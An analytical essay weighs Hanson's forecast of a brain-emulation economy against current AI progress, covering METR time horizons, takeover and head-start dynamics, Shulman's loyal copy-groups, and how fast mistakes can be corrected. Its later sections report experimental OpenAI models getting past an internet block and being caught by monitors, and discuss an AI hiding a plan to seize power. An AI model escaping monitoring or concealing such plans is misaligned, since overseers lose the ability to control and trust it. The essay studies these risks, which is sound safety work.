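METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that a model completes about half the time. In March 2025 the longest horizon on its mostly software-related tasks was around an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

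Even people who follow AI progress closely have guessed too low. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she thought that was far too conservative, as she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about twelve, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked the data and also found that the horizons were uncertain. They could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time barely changed.

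These tasks mostly have answers that a computer can check. Models do worse where success depends on judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Real work is also messier. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, and finds the extrapolated horizons 33 and 41 times too long at an 80% success rate. This is a serious objection to forecasts of superintelligence next year, but it gives much less support to Hanson's view that emulation will come before other AI. If horizons on real work doubled as fast as METR's, they would make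 up a 41-fold gap in about 19 months. Naam finds that OpenAI's horizons have grown more slowly than the extrapolations, but even with a ten-year delay, other AI would arrive before emulation.

If human-level AI takes two to four centuries, as Hanson estimated, the ten years since his book would have covered 2.5% to 5% of the distance. The world economy has not doubled in that time, but AI has gone from winning board games to completing software projects that take a skilled person a day or more. That seems like more than 5% of the way.

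Hanson misjudged the speed of AI progress more than its pattern. In 2019 he told AI Impacts that most innovation consists of many small steps, and that every earlier AI boom had impressive demonstrations but didn't lead to human-level AI. METR's trend does look like a series of steps, and no single discovery has produced human-level AI, but the steps came much faster than he expected.

There is also some evidence now on diminishing returns, since AI systems do part of the research that improves them. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that progress at Anthropic is about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably explains most of the increase. METR saw no diminishing returns strong enough to prevent further acceleration. But METR's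 *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this.

A doubled pace is consistent with Hanson's square-root rule, under which it would take only four times the research effort. It is harder to reconcile with his belief that AI research would stay roughly in step with innovation elsewhere. AI research has sped up while the wider economy has not, and this happened without ems.

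The evidence now strongly favours other AI arriving before ems. Emulation is still decades away, roughly as Hanson forecast, while other AI is perhaps centuries ahead of his forecast. For ems to come first, AI would have to stall for decades on the judgement tasks it now does badly, or governments would have to halt it and let emulation continue. Binder thought the possibility of such a halt was the best argument for investing in emulation, and put the chance that the world would both coordinate on a halt and have a use for ems at about 1%.

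### Whether ems would find work anyway

Hanson later defended his forecast with an argument that doesn't need ems to come first. He argued that old technologies often survive new ones. People still walk, build with wood and buy paper books, because these things do such varied jobs that no replacement is better at all of them. Asphalt replaced gravel on busy roads because the job there was simple. Mental work is extremely varied, so he expected AI to displace human minds gradually.

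Hanson argued that human workers share one handicap, the inability to move their brains to better hardware. Ems would not have it, so once ems and AI could run on the same computers, ems might win back many jobs that humans had lost. He added that brains integrate their abilities unusually well, whereas engineers build software from separate modules that age badly. Even if ems earned only 10% of world income at first, he thought his book would still be a useful guide. In the book he had given that at least a 5% chance, and he now raised it to 80%.

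The argument assumes that no team builds a general AI that can do nearly all mental work. Hanson thought the idea that a team would build one was close to crazy. But several companies already have models that are general in the sense that one model writes code, answers legal questions and proves theorems. Ems would have to compete with later versions of these systems, years after people had stopped being the best at many tasks.

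Ems would also be at a disadvantage if they ran on the same hardware as other AI. Binder estimates that the 20,000 chips needed for one em could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. Evolution shaped the brain under biological limits that chip designers don't face, and much of what the brain does is irrelevant to office work. Binder expects ems to keep only the jobs that need a particular human being, for that person's values or identity. Some such jobs would surely exist, but they would be a poor basis for an economy in which ems do most of the work.

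### What carries over to AI workers

The growth mechanism would work the same way if the copied workers were AI systems. The production functions include hours of work and units of capital, whether or not the workers are based on brains. Investors would still copy workers until pay fell towards the cost of hardware. Binder's limits on factories, fuel and building time would also apply, since he calculated them for robots and AI. The limit set by chip plants might loosen if each worker needed only a handful of chips instead of 20,000.

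The calculations about subjective time apply poorly to other kinds of AI. Hanson's figure of 1,000 times human speed depends on the length of a human career. A developer can train an AI model once and give the new skill to every copy, so the model's best speed doesn't depend on the length of a working life.

Losing human motives matters more. Hanson can say a lot about how ems would behave because, in his scenario, they are people who remember childhoods and want friends. Caplan, writing for Econlib (2016), complained that the whole analysis tacitly assumes ems are "just as human as you or me". That assumption has no such basis for other AI systems. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably invent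 one, because it learned the writing and not the mind that produced it. Similarly, if an AI acts like a decent colleague in familiar situations, that is limited evidence of how it would act in an economy unlike any before.

Binder doubts that ems would be more trustworthy than AI, because a small error in the learning rules could change an em's personality, and because developers can examine and test an AI model far more thoroughly than a scanned brain. Engineers would have to make sure that an em kept its human motives.

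The institutions Hanson forecasts depend on those motives. He expects ems to sign contracts, save, form clans and keep much of today's law, because people have long done such things. AI workers might not own property or bargain, and all their earnings might go to whoever runs them. Their closest equivalent to a clan would be all the copies of one model, and a few companies make the leading models.

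Hanson's assumption that ability stays fixed is the one that applies least well to other AI. His ems stay within about the human range, which is why his economy can grow so large without producing a superintelligence. AI developers keep improving their models, and now use the models to help do it. At the current pace measured by METR, the models' time horizon would grow 16-fold in a little over 14 months, which is within the length Hanson gives for the whole em era.

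In Hanson's scenario, ems have a long history before anything replaces them. AI workers, by contrast, could surpass human ability while the first round of new factories was still under construction.

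## Why many actors share the growth, and when one could dominate

Hanson expects many firms, cities and groups of ems to share the growth of the em era. An economy that doubles every month can stay balanced if its members grow at about the same pace, so his forecast depends on what would stop one of them from growing much faster than the rest. He argued the point most fully in late 2008, in a long exchange of blog posts with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thought a single AI could outgrow the rest of the world within weeks, or at most a couple of years. The exchange, which included guest posts by the economist James Miller and the AI risk researcher Carl Shulman, later became a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

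### Why leads tend to stay small

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool. It plans to develop tools useful for improving one another, keep every improvement to itself, and emerge only when it can undercut most of the world's industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

The nearest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that his team use computers to build tools for building better tools. In 1968 the team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up, and its inventions never made the team dramatically more productive. Hanson's explanation is that a useful tool needs thousands of small improvements as well as a few big ideas, and those improvements usually come from a large community of makers and users.

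Yudkowsky thought Engelbart had controlled too little of the process he was trying to speed up. If a team produces 1% of the progress it depends on, making the team 50% more productive speeds up that progress by only half a percent. Engelbart bought his chips and electricity from other people and couldn't improve either. A project would have to bring most of its supply chain and research in-house to grow far faster than the rest of the world.

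Hanson listed some fifteen conditions that affect how far the winner of a technological race finishes ahead. The gap is smaller if information leaks, if competitors share standards and need one another's products, or if they own shares in one another. It is larger if quality depends on a few crucial choices, or if the first to find a resource can easily seize it. He thinks leaks explain much of why past leads differed in size. Humans left chimpanzees far behind because a useful gene can't cross from one species to another. Farming and industry spread among people who could copy their neighbours, so the pioneers had much smaller leads. Britain industrialised first and became extremely powerful, but it never outgrew the rest of the world combined. Hanson allows that a leading em nation might dominate as much as Britain once did.

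In his 1999 essay *Dreams of Autarky*, Hanson complained that futurists picture factories, space colonies and AI projects as self-sufficient villages. A laboratory that relies on advances made all over the world can't get far ahead of everyone else. Binder's growth model, in which 398 sectors buy from one another, gives some idea of how much a project would have to own to grow without trading.

But very fast growth would weaken this check. An economy that doubles every month grows by nearly 40% in the two weeks a cargo spends at sea, so buyers would pay a lot more for a part made nearby. Hanson expects ems to make things locally, because physical transport seems very slow to a mind running at 1,000 times human speed. Regions that supply themselves would have less to lose by cutting off a rival.

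Much of the 2008 disagreement was about method. In his June post *Outside View of Singularity*, Hanson had argued that people who imagine a future event in detail forget how quickly errors accumulate, and that the record of similar events is a better guide. Yudkowsky denied that farming and industry were similar enough to a machine that rewrites its own code. Hanson put the chance that a hand-coded AI would go suddenly from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at under 1%, and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%. The historical record favours Hanson, but it is short. Only farming and industry arose among people who could imitate one another, and neither gave its pioneers workers they could duplicate.

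### The race to build the first em

In *Emulations Go Foom*, Hanson concluded that the first group to build a working em would not be much more than a year ahead of its competitors. He reasoned that a project with a 1% chance of success might be worth a trillion dollars to society, but nobody able to raise that much would believe in it. Once the cost fell below a billion dollars, dozens of groups would try. Most would fail within a decade, and the others would learn from their failures. Hanson couldn't imagine many different ways to emulate a brain, so he expected competitors to adopt whatever worked without having to start again.

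At that point the winner might have an em too expensive to employ. Its engineers would look for shortcuts, and Hanson expected them to cut the cost by several orders of magnitude before further savings became hard to find. Some project would start selling em labour once it was cheaper than human labour. Selling would help rivals learn how the ems worked, but the revenue would be very hard to refuse. Regulators and customers might take months or years to accept the product. The first team to build a working em might not be the first to sell one, and another team might be first to make ems really cheap, so the leader could earn trillions of dollars without coming close to ruling the world.

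This story is most believable if good scans and cell models arrive while computers are still expensive. Ems would then start out costing more than people and displace them gradually. In Miller's guest post, a group with $300 million might rent $3 billion worth of computers for a thousand hours and run a single em at a tenth of human speed. Everyone would then know what was coming years before ems dominated the economy. Binder's estimate that an early em would need 20,000 chips also suggests that ems would be expensive at first.

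Hanson conceded in *Total Tech Wars* that if computers are already cheap and the last missing piece is a model of some type of cell, the team that finds it could run an enormous workforce at once. He added that a team that believed it was fighting for survival might refuse to cooperate with anyone and turn its breakthrough into an overwhelming military advantage.

### When ems design better ems

Shulman replied in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* that the decisive period begins when an em engineer becomes cheaper than a human one. From then on, the leading project can expand without hiring by copying its best engineers, who already know the design, as many times as its hardware allows.

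He described the feedback with three quantities. The stock of research so far, s, is measured in researcher-years. The amount of hardware is h, and e is the number of em researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Research then accumulates at the rate:

ds/dt = h × e(s)

More research makes ems cheaper to run, and cheaper ems do more research. If e rises in proportion to s, the stock of research doubles at regular intervals, and ten times the hardware makes each interval a tenth as long. If e rises only with the square root of s, each doubling takes longer than the last. If e rises faster than in proportion, the doublings come faster and faster until something outside the equation stops them. Shulman argued that steady growth would require e to depend on s in just the right way, and that a project with ten times the hardware needed for steady growth would produce an explosion of improvements.

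A government could supply that hardware by handing over the country's server farms. A private firm might have fast ems write music, books and games, sell them anonymously online, and spend the money on more computing. The firm would need to be discreet, because Shulman doubted that any American or Chinese president who understood the technology would leave it in private hands.

Diminishing returns to research alone do not defeat this argument. Suppose 2,000 people have brought the project this far, and a government then provides enough hardware for ten million copies, increasing the research staff 5,000-fold. Even if progress rises only with the square root of the number of researchers, as Hanson believes, it becomes about 70 times faster, so the project does a year's work every five days. Hanson's stronger argument is that the easy savings run out. The project would quickly make ems several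 orders of magnitude cheaper, and then progress would slow. It would have very cheap ems, but it would still need factories and power stations to make much use of them.

Hanson replied that Shulman had ignored opportunity cost. Suppose an em costs $1 an hour to run and would earn $10 an hour if the project rented it out. Using the em for research instead costs the project that $10 an hour, which is what a competitor would pay for the same labour. Making ems therefore gives a firm wealth, but no special advantage in finding better ways to make them.

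This works if the leader rents its ems to anyone who will pay. Shulman argued that the leader may prefer not to, since selling ems gives away the design and lowers the price. Competitors then couldn't hire them at any price. Miller observed that a rival with good prospects could still borrow all the money it needed, and Shulman answered that lenders would have to trust the courts to enforce repayment. Money also can't eliminate the months a rival needs to develop its own ems, and that delay is what matters in a fast economy.

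### What a head start is worth

If none of the leader's knowledge or products reach its followers, a head start multiplies its size relative to theirs by 2^(head start ÷ doubling time).

| Head start | Economy doubles every 15 years | Every year | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 1.001 | 1.01 | 1.2 |
| One month | 1.004 | 1.06 | 2 |
| Three months | 1.01 | 1.2 | 8 |
| One year | 1.05 | 2 | 4,096 |

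Hanson allowed the first em project a one-year lead, which would be modest at today's growth rate but overwhelming in an economy that doubles every month. Growth would start more slowly than that. On Binder's figures, energy output would take 2.4 to 4.3 years to double the first time, so the leader would be only a sixth to a third larger than a rival a year behind. The greater danger comes later, if someone makes a further breakthrough that others can't quickly copy when the economy is already doubling monthly.

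The danger of a head start also depends on the leader's initial size, since the leader has to outgrow everyone else combined. The next table assumes that the leader doubles every month while the rest of the world barely grows.

| Leader's starting share of world output | Share after three months | Share after a year | Time to equal everyone else combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 73% | 99.9% | 1.6 months |
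| 10% | 47% | 99.8% | 3.2 months |
| 1% | 7% | 98% | 6.6 months |
| 0.01% | 0.08% | 29% | 13.3 months |

A superpower that kept an advance secret for three months could end up with most of the world's output. A company that started with a ten-thousandth of the world's output would have to keep the secret for over a year to do the same. Hanson therefore has much better grounds for doubting that a small project could dominate than anyone would have for doubting that a large country could.

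Once followers grow as fast as the leader, a leader eight times as large as its rival stays eight times as large, but if one bloc keeps growing faster, its relative advantage compounds. A bloc that doubles every three weeks doubles 17⅓ times a year, while one that doubles every four weeks doubles 13 times, so the ratio of the faster bloc's size to the slower one's grows about 20-fold in a year. At today's speeds, with one country doubling every 15 years and another every 11¼, the ratio would take 195 years to grow that much.

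Copying can close such a gap early. Suppose the three-week bloc owes its speed to a method that its rival adopts after some delay. The number of doublings it gains is:

delay × (1/3 − 1/4), with the delay in weeks

If the rival needs a month to copy the method, the leader grows 28% relative to the rival. The gain is 65% if copying takes two months, and the leader's relative size becomes four and a half times as large if copying takes six. So a leak can keep growth shared only if it happens within a few doubling times. That may be hard, because keeping a secret for one month gives ems running at 1,000 times human speed 83 subjective years to build on it. Rivals have fast ems too, but those ems can't start building on the method until they obtain it.

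A bloc can also pull ahead without a secret, by reinvesting more of its output. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives the example of two equally large countries that could each grow at 80% a year, compounded continuously, if they reinvested everything. One does, and the other reinvests half. After two years, the first produces about twice as much as the second. If full reinvestment meant doubling every month, the twofold gap would appear after two months, and after a year it would be 64-fold. The second country can match the first's growth rate only by consuming less, not by copying a design, and its people may not agree to that in time.

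This matters more for ems than for us because Hanson expects em growth to depend more on adding workers and machines than on new ideas. A project with one brilliant idea would therefore gain less, which supports his case against a takeover by a small team, but a government that could force its population to save would gain more.

Yudkowsky imagined a much shorter lead being decisive. In *Total Nano Domination*, ems run at 10,000 times human speed and molecular machines can rebuild any hardware immediately. One state finds a way to make its ems think 50% faster, 50 minutes before anyone else. Those 50 minutes are nearly a year to the ems, long enough to find more improvements of the same size. He admitted the scenario fails if ems arrive while computers are still too slow to run them quickly. The scenario also needs factories far faster than any that Binder studied, so it has little bearing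 on an economy that doubles every month or more slowly.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its holder to take complete control of the world. He reasoned that if machine intelligence went from about human level to far beyond it within hours, days or weeks, one project would probably finish before a second got going. If this took many years or decades, several projects would probably rise together. In between, he thought either outcome was possible. Measured in calendar time, Hanson's transition of five to ten years looks fairly safe. His em era looks less safe, because an edge that lasts a few months could be decisive.

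Suppose one country's AI models are three months behind another's. Today's world economy grows by about 1% in three months, so the gap gives the leading country little economic advantage. If AI workers ran an economy that doubled every month, the leader's economy would grow eightfold in the three months its rival took to catch up.

### A thousand clans and a few cities

Even if nobody takes over, Hanson's em world is far more concentrated than ours. A clan consists of all the copies of one original human, and Hanson expects most wages to go to the thousand most productive clans. If a trillion ems belonged to a thousand clans of equal size, each clan would have a billion members with the same childhood memories. Clans would act as units when they borrow, accept legal liability, bargain over pay and take part in politics. They would avoid situations in which their members argue or compete with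 each other, and discriminate against ems from less common clans. Em firms would also be larger than today's and have higher market shares.

Most ems would live in a few big city-states. Cities today stop growing partly because travel across them gets too slow, but most ems could meet anyone in their city through virtual reality. Hanson thinks cities this large would fight fewer small wars and more big ones.

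Hanson also thinks strong central rulers would be more feasible among ems than among humans. A human dictator has limited time and has to trust deputies who may be plotting. An em ruler could run faster than its subjects and fill sensitive posts with short-lived copies of itself. It could also justify a secret decision without revealing the secret. A copy of the ruler and a copy of a doubtful citizen would go into a "safe", a sealed computer that outputs only a single yes or no. The ruler's copy would explain everything, and the original citizen would learn only whether a copy with exactly the same mind found the explanation convincing.

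Age would limit such rulers somewhat. Hanson expects minds to become inflexible after a few subjective centuries, which pass in a few months at 1,000 times human speed. A younger copy could take over, but it would lack the older copy's experience. Hanson also expects shifting coalitions of clans to dominate politics in many firms and cities. Such politics would be expensive and unstable, but it would give a ruler some opposition.

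One power takes much longer to dominate when it has many rivals. Suppose five city-states start at equal size, and one doubles every three weeks while the other four take four weeks. It would equal the other four combined after 24 weeks. With the same advantage, one of a thousand equal clans would need 2.3 years to outgrow the rest combined, which is longer than Hanson expects the whole era to last. A thousand independent clans would therefore protect fairly well against domination, but a handful of cities would not. Other AI would probably resemble the cities, because only a few companies make the leading models.

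### Copies that act as one

Shulman doubted that ems would stay as independent as Hanson's argument requires. In a comment on *Emulations Go Foom*, he called copying one em an easy way to build a cartel of unprecedented size and cohesion. Hanson answered that even twins fight, and that companies would choose whom to scan based on productivity, not devotion.

Shulman (2010) developed the idea in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, which considers groups of related ems whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. The founders of such a group would start with someone who has suitable loyalties. They would put many copies of that person through psychological tests and staged temptations, inspect the software directly, and save a version that passed. Every worker would be a fresh copy of that version, and the group would delete and replace each copy after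 a short time, before its values could change.

Some people might volunteer. Shulman cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys the body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Someone who held that view might not mind deletion much, as long as other copies carried on.

Shulman also expected these groups to do well in a competitive market. They could save an em at its most alert and use that version for every short task, or try thousands of ways of teaching the same em, keep the best graduate and delete the rest. They could also keep a valuable design to themselves without patents, because no member would sell it. When most workers earn little more than their hardware costs, even a modest advantage lets one group outbid the others for computers. If only one country allowed such groups and the economy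 doubled every few weeks, Shulman thought that country could quickly come to hold most economic and military power.

Deterrence might fail too. Shulman imagines two powers, either of which could destroy the other in a first strike but would lose 90% of its own population to retaliation. Ordinary individuals would find that loss unbearable, but a group that deletes and replaces its members every day might treat it as a temporary loss of hardware. Fast growth makes a first strike more tempting. If the surviving tenth could keep doubling every month, the attacker would be back to its old size in a little over three months, compared with 50 years at today's pace.

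In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson replied that loyalty is strong in small units and weak in large ones, both in nature and in human organisations. A team shares its values more closely than a nation does, which suggests that shared values become harder to maintain as a group grows. Copies that do different jobs also learn different things, and there may be no way to merge what they have learned into one mind. A group that keeps returning to a single saved version would lose most of that knowledge and fall behind in innovation. Property, contracts and trade already give people most of the benefits of cooperation more easily. He granted that em organisations might be somewhat larger than ours, but saw no reason for them to grow to include the whole world.

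This is a good answer to the claim that competition must end in one giant group, but it is less reassuring about a coup in a single city. A ruler could seize power with identical soldiers, police officers and officials, and Shulman expects saved copies to suit those jobs. The copies wouldn't also need to be the best plumbers, accountants and engineers. Ordinary clans could keep innovating while the loyal copies watched them.

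Shulman had already tried to show that Hanson's scenario requires very obedient ems. In *"Evicting" Brain Emulations*, a server farm runs millions of copies of a programmer called Alice. Customers switch to a new programming language, an em called Bob learns it, and the owner prepares to evict the Alices to make room for Bobs. Millions of skilled workers who are about to die may well fight back, and other clans that expect the same fate may join them. Shulman argued that if the owner can make the Alices accept eviction, somebody could use the same control to build an army of ems and take over the world.

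Hanson answered that copies could agree before they are made that their lives will end when they can no longer pay for hardware. He noted that farmers have long faced starvation when their land didn't produce enough food. His argument has some merit. People who accept bankruptcy rules don't usually help their landlord overthrow the government, so ems might obey eviction law without being blindly loyal to anyone. But an owner could also use Shulman's tests to look for the exceptional people who would help, and would need to find only one, who could then be copied many times.

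### What would keep growth shared

For growth to stay shared, new methods would have to spread before they give their discoverer a dominant lead. If one of five equal city-states that double every four weeks discovers how to double every three weeks, the others have 24 weeks to adopt the method before the discoverer becomes larger than all of them combined. If it discovers how to double every two weeks, they have eight weeks.

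Several regions would also need similar rates of saving and complete supply chains, because a region that can't make its own chips or power stations can't use what it learns. Investment across borders could make up for some differences, since outsiders who own a third of a fast-growing city receive a third of its profits. But their shares are worth only as much as the city's courts and rulers will honour. Finally, no major power could let a single group of identical copies run all its armed forces and computing centres, however efficient the copies were.

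Yudkowsky doubted that such conditions could always hold. In his comments on *Total Tech Wars*, he described technologies that advance so gradually that nobody pulls far ahead, even if everyone keeps secrets. He thought progress in molecular manufacturing would probably be steeper, so one participant would dominate if everyone hid their work, but sharing could prevent this. He expected AI to contain cliffs, discoveries so large that whoever made the next one could take over even after years of honest cooperation.

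Hanson worried more that talk of a fight for dominance would bring one about. Countries that expect a fight to the death have reason to hide their discoveries, seize private projects and stop trading, which would remove the checks he relies on to keep any one actor from dominating. His warning is sound for technologies that sharing can make safe, but if the last step in developing a technology brings a sudden, large jump in capability, sharing everything up to that step would not protect anyone.

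Bostrom pointed out that even if several powers survive the arrival of ems, the world could still unite later. Better AI might give one power a decisive lead, groups of identical copies might outcompete everyone else, or the powers might merge by treaty.

Shulman suggested how ems could police a treaty. Each power would contribute copies to joint inspection teams, which would run on software that all the powers could examine. The teams could inspect anything anywhere, but could send out only short, public messages, and would regularly be reset to an earlier saved state so that they carried no secrets home. Any member could raise the alarm independently. Powers that distrusted each other could then ban dangerous research without giving up their independence all at once. Shulman wrote that such methods, extended to the whole world, could produce a single global authority, and that copies with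 fixed values could enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent dictatorship equally well.

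## How much time there is to notice and fix mistakes

Copying a rival's method, inspecting its laboratories and dealing with anything else that goes wrong in a fast economy all take time. Somebody has to notice the fault, choose a remedy and apply it. Those steps make up one correction round, and the number of rounds that fit into one doubling of the economy depends on whether humans or ems carry them out.

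### By the human calendar

If the economy doubles every month instead of every 15 years, people have 1/180 as much calendar time to respond to each doubling. At today's rate, the economy grows by about 20% during a government's four-year term. With monthly doubling, it would grow that much in eight days. During a six-month public inquiry, the economy now grows by 2%, but with monthly doubling it would become 64 times as large.

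| Time taken | Growth if the economy doubles every 15 years | Every year | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 0.09% | 1.3% | 17% |
| Eleven days | 0.14% | 2.1% | 29% |
| Six months | 2.3% | 41% | 64-fold |
| Four years | 20% | 16-fold | about 280 trillion-fold |

Yearly doubling is close to the pace Binder calculated for factories using known methods. Human institutions would struggle at that speed too, but annual inspections would still produce one report per doubling.

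The 11 days in the table come from a real correction round in September 2026, when experimental OpenAI models got past a block on their internet access. 吴 (2026), in *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练*, reports that the company's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes. Human reviewers stepped in three minutes later and ended the training run after two and a half hours. The company also suspended training of its advanced models for 11 days, until 1 October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). If the world economy had been doubling every month, the rest of it would have grown by 29% during that halt.

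Delay does the most damage when the harm grows along with the economy. On Binder's figures, monthly doubling would cover all the world's land with solar panels within nine months if energy use kept pace. Three months before full coverage, the panels would take up only an eighth of the land, so a parliament that began debating a limit then and took three months would be too late to save any farmland.

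### By the em clock

At 1,000 times human speed, an em lives through about 83 years in a month. It would experience economic growth of 0.8% a year, compared with Hanson's figure of 4.7% for our economy. An em government with a four-year term would face an election every 35 hours of our time, and the economy would grow by 3.4% between elections. A six-month em inquiry would finish in under four and a half hours of our time, before the economy had grown by half a percent. In experienced time, ems would have five or six times as long as we do to respond to each doubling.

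But fast minds shorten only the part of a round that consists of thinking and talking:

rounds per doubling = T / (D/s + P)

T is the doubling time, D is how long the thinking would take at human speed, s is the speed of the minds doing it, and P is the calendar time needed for physical work. The table assumes each remedy needs a year of thought.

| Physical work in each round | Humans, economy doubling every 15 years | Ems at 1,000 times human speed, doubling every month |
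|---|---|---|
| None | 15 rounds per doubling | 83 |
| One day | 15 | 22 |
| One week | 15 | 4 |
| One month | 14 | 1 |
| Three months | 12 | 0.3 |

Ems lose their advantage once the physical work takes more than about 40 hours. They could rewrite a bad law or a faulty program dozens of times in the month the economy takes to double. But if a weakness in a new type of power station shows up only after the station has run for a month, the economy will have doubled before anyone notices the problem. The same applies to an illness that develops slowly in humans.

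Disasters in em society would also come more often in human time. Hanson observes that instability in em civilisation limits the life expectancy of very slow ems and of humans. Suppose em society fell into civil war once every 500 subjective years. Many ems would work a whole career without seeing one, but humans would face one every six months.

### What humans would have to leave to ems

Humans could take part in very few of these rounds. If a human official took a week to approve a remedy, the ems would experience a wait of 19 years. Even a delay while the official slept for a night would feel like eleven months to them. Human approval would therefore either slow ems to near human speed or become a formality, and cities competing for growth would have a strong incentive to make it a formality.

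So ems would take over correcting mistakes, and humans would have to trust them to watch for harms that affect only humans, such as the loss of farmland, since ems don't eat. Humans would also have to trust ems to report honestly, even though people could read only a tiny fraction of the reports, and to accept remedies that made ems poorer. Ems would have to keep doing this as their governments and customs changed, over a thousand subjective years for every calendar year.

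Some em institutions might help catch mistakes. Hanson suggests that short-lived police copies could search private files and report only the crimes they found. Supervisors could also run faster than the workers they watch. A supervisor running eight times as fast would have eight hours to examine each hour of work. But Hanson expects favouritism within clans to cause more trouble than family favouritism does among humans, and to make professional experts less reliable. Inspectors would have to come from outside the managers' clan, because those within it would share the managers' childhood and probably their blind spots.

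A human owner might prefer to send an em of himself. Hanson expects the first scans to destroy the brain, so at first nobody could do this and survive. Even with harmless scans, the em would live through 250 years in three months. By then its mind would be growing inflexible and it might no longer want what its owner wanted, so the owner would need a new scan every few months.

Hanson doesn't think humans need perfect control. In a March 2023 post on Overcoming Bias, he compares the problem to one that shareholders and citizens already have, which is that managers and politicians use their positions to gain at the expense of the people they serve. Economists call these gains rents, and Hanson takes their size as a rough measure of how badly control fails today. People who are culturally distant from their leaders, such as the poor, usually lose more. Humans would be slower, less capable and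 culturally distant compared with the ems or AIs running things, so he allows that rents might double or even quadruple. He finds that tolerable because competition limits rents and humans would still have a rich and growing future.

This is reasonable for steady losses, such as overpaid managers and padded fees, as long as ems leave humans their property. But people can pay rents only while they have something to pay with, so the size of today's rents is a poor guide to the chance of a failure that humans could not recover from.

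### Testing during the transition

Humans would have a better chance to find faults themselves during the transition, because the economy would grow slowly enough for human institutions to keep up for much of that time. Hanson expects the transition to last roughly a decade, based on past growth modes. In the 2023 post, he called this "plenty of time" for the tests that engineers already use on big computer systems to reveal alignment problems, meaning behaviour that departs from the owners' goals. He also argued that people learn to control a technology mainly by working with real examples, and that nobody in 1500 could have done much to prepare for controlling the companies or weapons of the twentieth century. Similarly, in *Conversation with Robin Hanson on AI risk and forecasting* in 2019, he said he expected concrete signs of problems before it was too late.

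A decade allows ten annual reviews, but most of the growth would come between the last few. If growth followed Hanson's 2008 timetable, the last two reviews would each cover about ten doublings. Reviewers in the early years would have time to study each system, though these systems would do only a small part of the world's work. Early testing would therefore help only to the extent that early systems resemble later ones.

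Liron Shapira, the podcast host who had questioned Hanson's extrapolation, replied to the post in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*. He argued that to judge whether a 100-megaton bomb falling on New York would cause human extinction, people would work out what the explosion does, rather than reason that past economic transitions took decades. Shapira thinks AI calls for the same approach. He believes AI will start to improve itself uncontrollably somewhere near human ability, and he compares the present to a pile of uranium approaching a chain reaction. In *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis*, written after a later debate, he added that the warning data might arrive over a year, a month or a day.

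The uranium comparison supports Hanson more than Shapira may have intended. The physicists who built the first reactor in 1942 measured how close it was to a chain reaction as they added each layer. This let them predict when the reaction would start, though it depended on their knowing what to measure.

In the comments, Hanson objected that Shapira kept invoking an AI that was already superintelligent. He said its intelligence couldn't explain why its owners had failed to notice and control its early growth. Another commenter answered that ordinary human failings would be enough to explain that failure. In 2023, developers had no good measure of the abilities that might make a model dangerous, and no automatic way to stop training when a measure passed some limit. Even if a firm had both, staff might examine the halted model, find nothing wrong and resume training. Or they might turn to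 safety research, until an impatient employee took the new design to a less careful rival.

Hanson replied that businesses track their revenue in great detail, so a firm losing customers would soon investigate. The commenter, who had written a lot of software, said that firms often can't trace lost revenue to a particular bug. Customers also put up with bugs because switching is expensive and there are few alternatives. An AI that planned to seize power would also have no reason to upset customers beforehand.

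Hanson's revenue test catches faults that customers notice and dislike, which include many ordinary ones, but the commenter is right that it would miss a concealed plan. Later events partly support Hanson on circuit-breakers, because at least one company built them after something went wrong. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the procedures OpenAI announced in August after a hack of the AI company Hugging Face. Monitoring tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and staff must pause the run if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A month later, models got out by another route, and the monitors caught them. The first corrections had left gaps, but the company had time to make further corrections.

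That hour would be much too long for humans watching ems, because an em running at 1,000 times human speed would have done six weeks of work before anyone had to pause it.

### Faults that show late, or not at all

Early use can reveal problems that formal tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks. When a limited group inside the company began using it, they saw new kinds of failure that existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from what it had learned. Hanson recommends this kind of learning from real systems. It worked in this case because few people were using the model and the company could withdraw it.

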